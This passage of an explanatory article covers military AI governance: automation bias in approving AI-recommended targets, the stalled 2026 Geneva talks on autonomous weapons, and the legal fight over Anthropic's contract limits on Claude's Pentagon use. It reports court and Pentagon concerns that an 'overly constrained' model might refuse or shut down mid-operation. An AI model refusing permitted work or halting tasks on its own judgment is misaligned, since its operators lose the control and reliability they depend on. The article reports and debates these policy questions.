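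An officer could therefore approve 1,000 computer-generated targets in a day, spending 20 seconds on each, and the directive would not classify any part of the process as an autonomous weapon. Without this exclusion, senior officials might have to review every map and spreadsheet that helps staff to plan an attack. But the exclusion depends on human approval, and the evidence on automation bias shows that people can approve a computer's recommendations with little scrutiny.

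Just Security notes that AI in the Iran war already performed or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired. It recommends that the revised directive cover these uses more clearly. Until then, recommendation software is subject mainly to the general duties to distinguish and verify. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and some lawyers argue that this includes targeting software.

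### One objection is enough

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding agreement, according to the legal news service JURIST. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argued that the existing law of war was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

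The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block treaty negotiations by formally objecting. Under a two-thirds rule, the support of 86 members would have been enough to start them.

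The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that philosophers and diplomats define differently.

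Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and several European countries have recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia. Consensus gives the main military powers a veto, but a treaty without them wouldn't bind the armed forces most likely to use the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons also might not have applied to Minab, because the usual definition covers only systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

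### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

In early 2026, with no treaty and only a flexible directive in place, some of the most specific limits on military AI were in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company in the autumn of 2025 to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

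Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, and that no company should have a veto. An official said that Anthropic had suggested the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use.

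Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws meant to keep unsafe products out of government systems. Federal courts reached opposite results on the two designations.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation, which was made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence showed that once the military had installed Claude, the company couldn't monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

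On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The second law is broader and covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic can't alter a model the military has installed, but it shapes each new version through training, and the judges thought the Pentagon couldn't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

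Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it. The second designation is still in force for now.

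### Should a supplier's contract restrain an army?

A developer knows how its model fails and is entitled to say that the product isn't fit for a particular use. An aircraft maker does the same when it sets a maximum load. Anthropic's claim about reliability was of this kind, but its objection to mass surveillance was partly a judgement about what the law should allow, which legislators normally decide.

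Contract terms are also a weak form of control. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and the company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone told it. A civilian harmed by a breach would have no obvious way to enforce the contract. The Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer conditions, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised the concerns it raised. The limits also had the same gap as Directive 3000.09, because a ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't stop a model from ranking targets for a person to approve.

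In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative policy institute, argues that the military can't depend on a company that keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology. That is a good reason to refuse contract terms that could let a supplier interrupt an operation, such as a requirement to call the company during a battle. It is a weaker objection to limits that both sides agree on before the software is in use, since the Pentagon can reject them and buy elsewhere.

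"All lawful uses" is not a sufficient limit while the law is unclear. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress is better placed than a company to set the limits, because its members answer to voters and a statute would apply to every supplier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step in that direction in July, but the rules won't bind the Pentagon unless Congress passes them into law.
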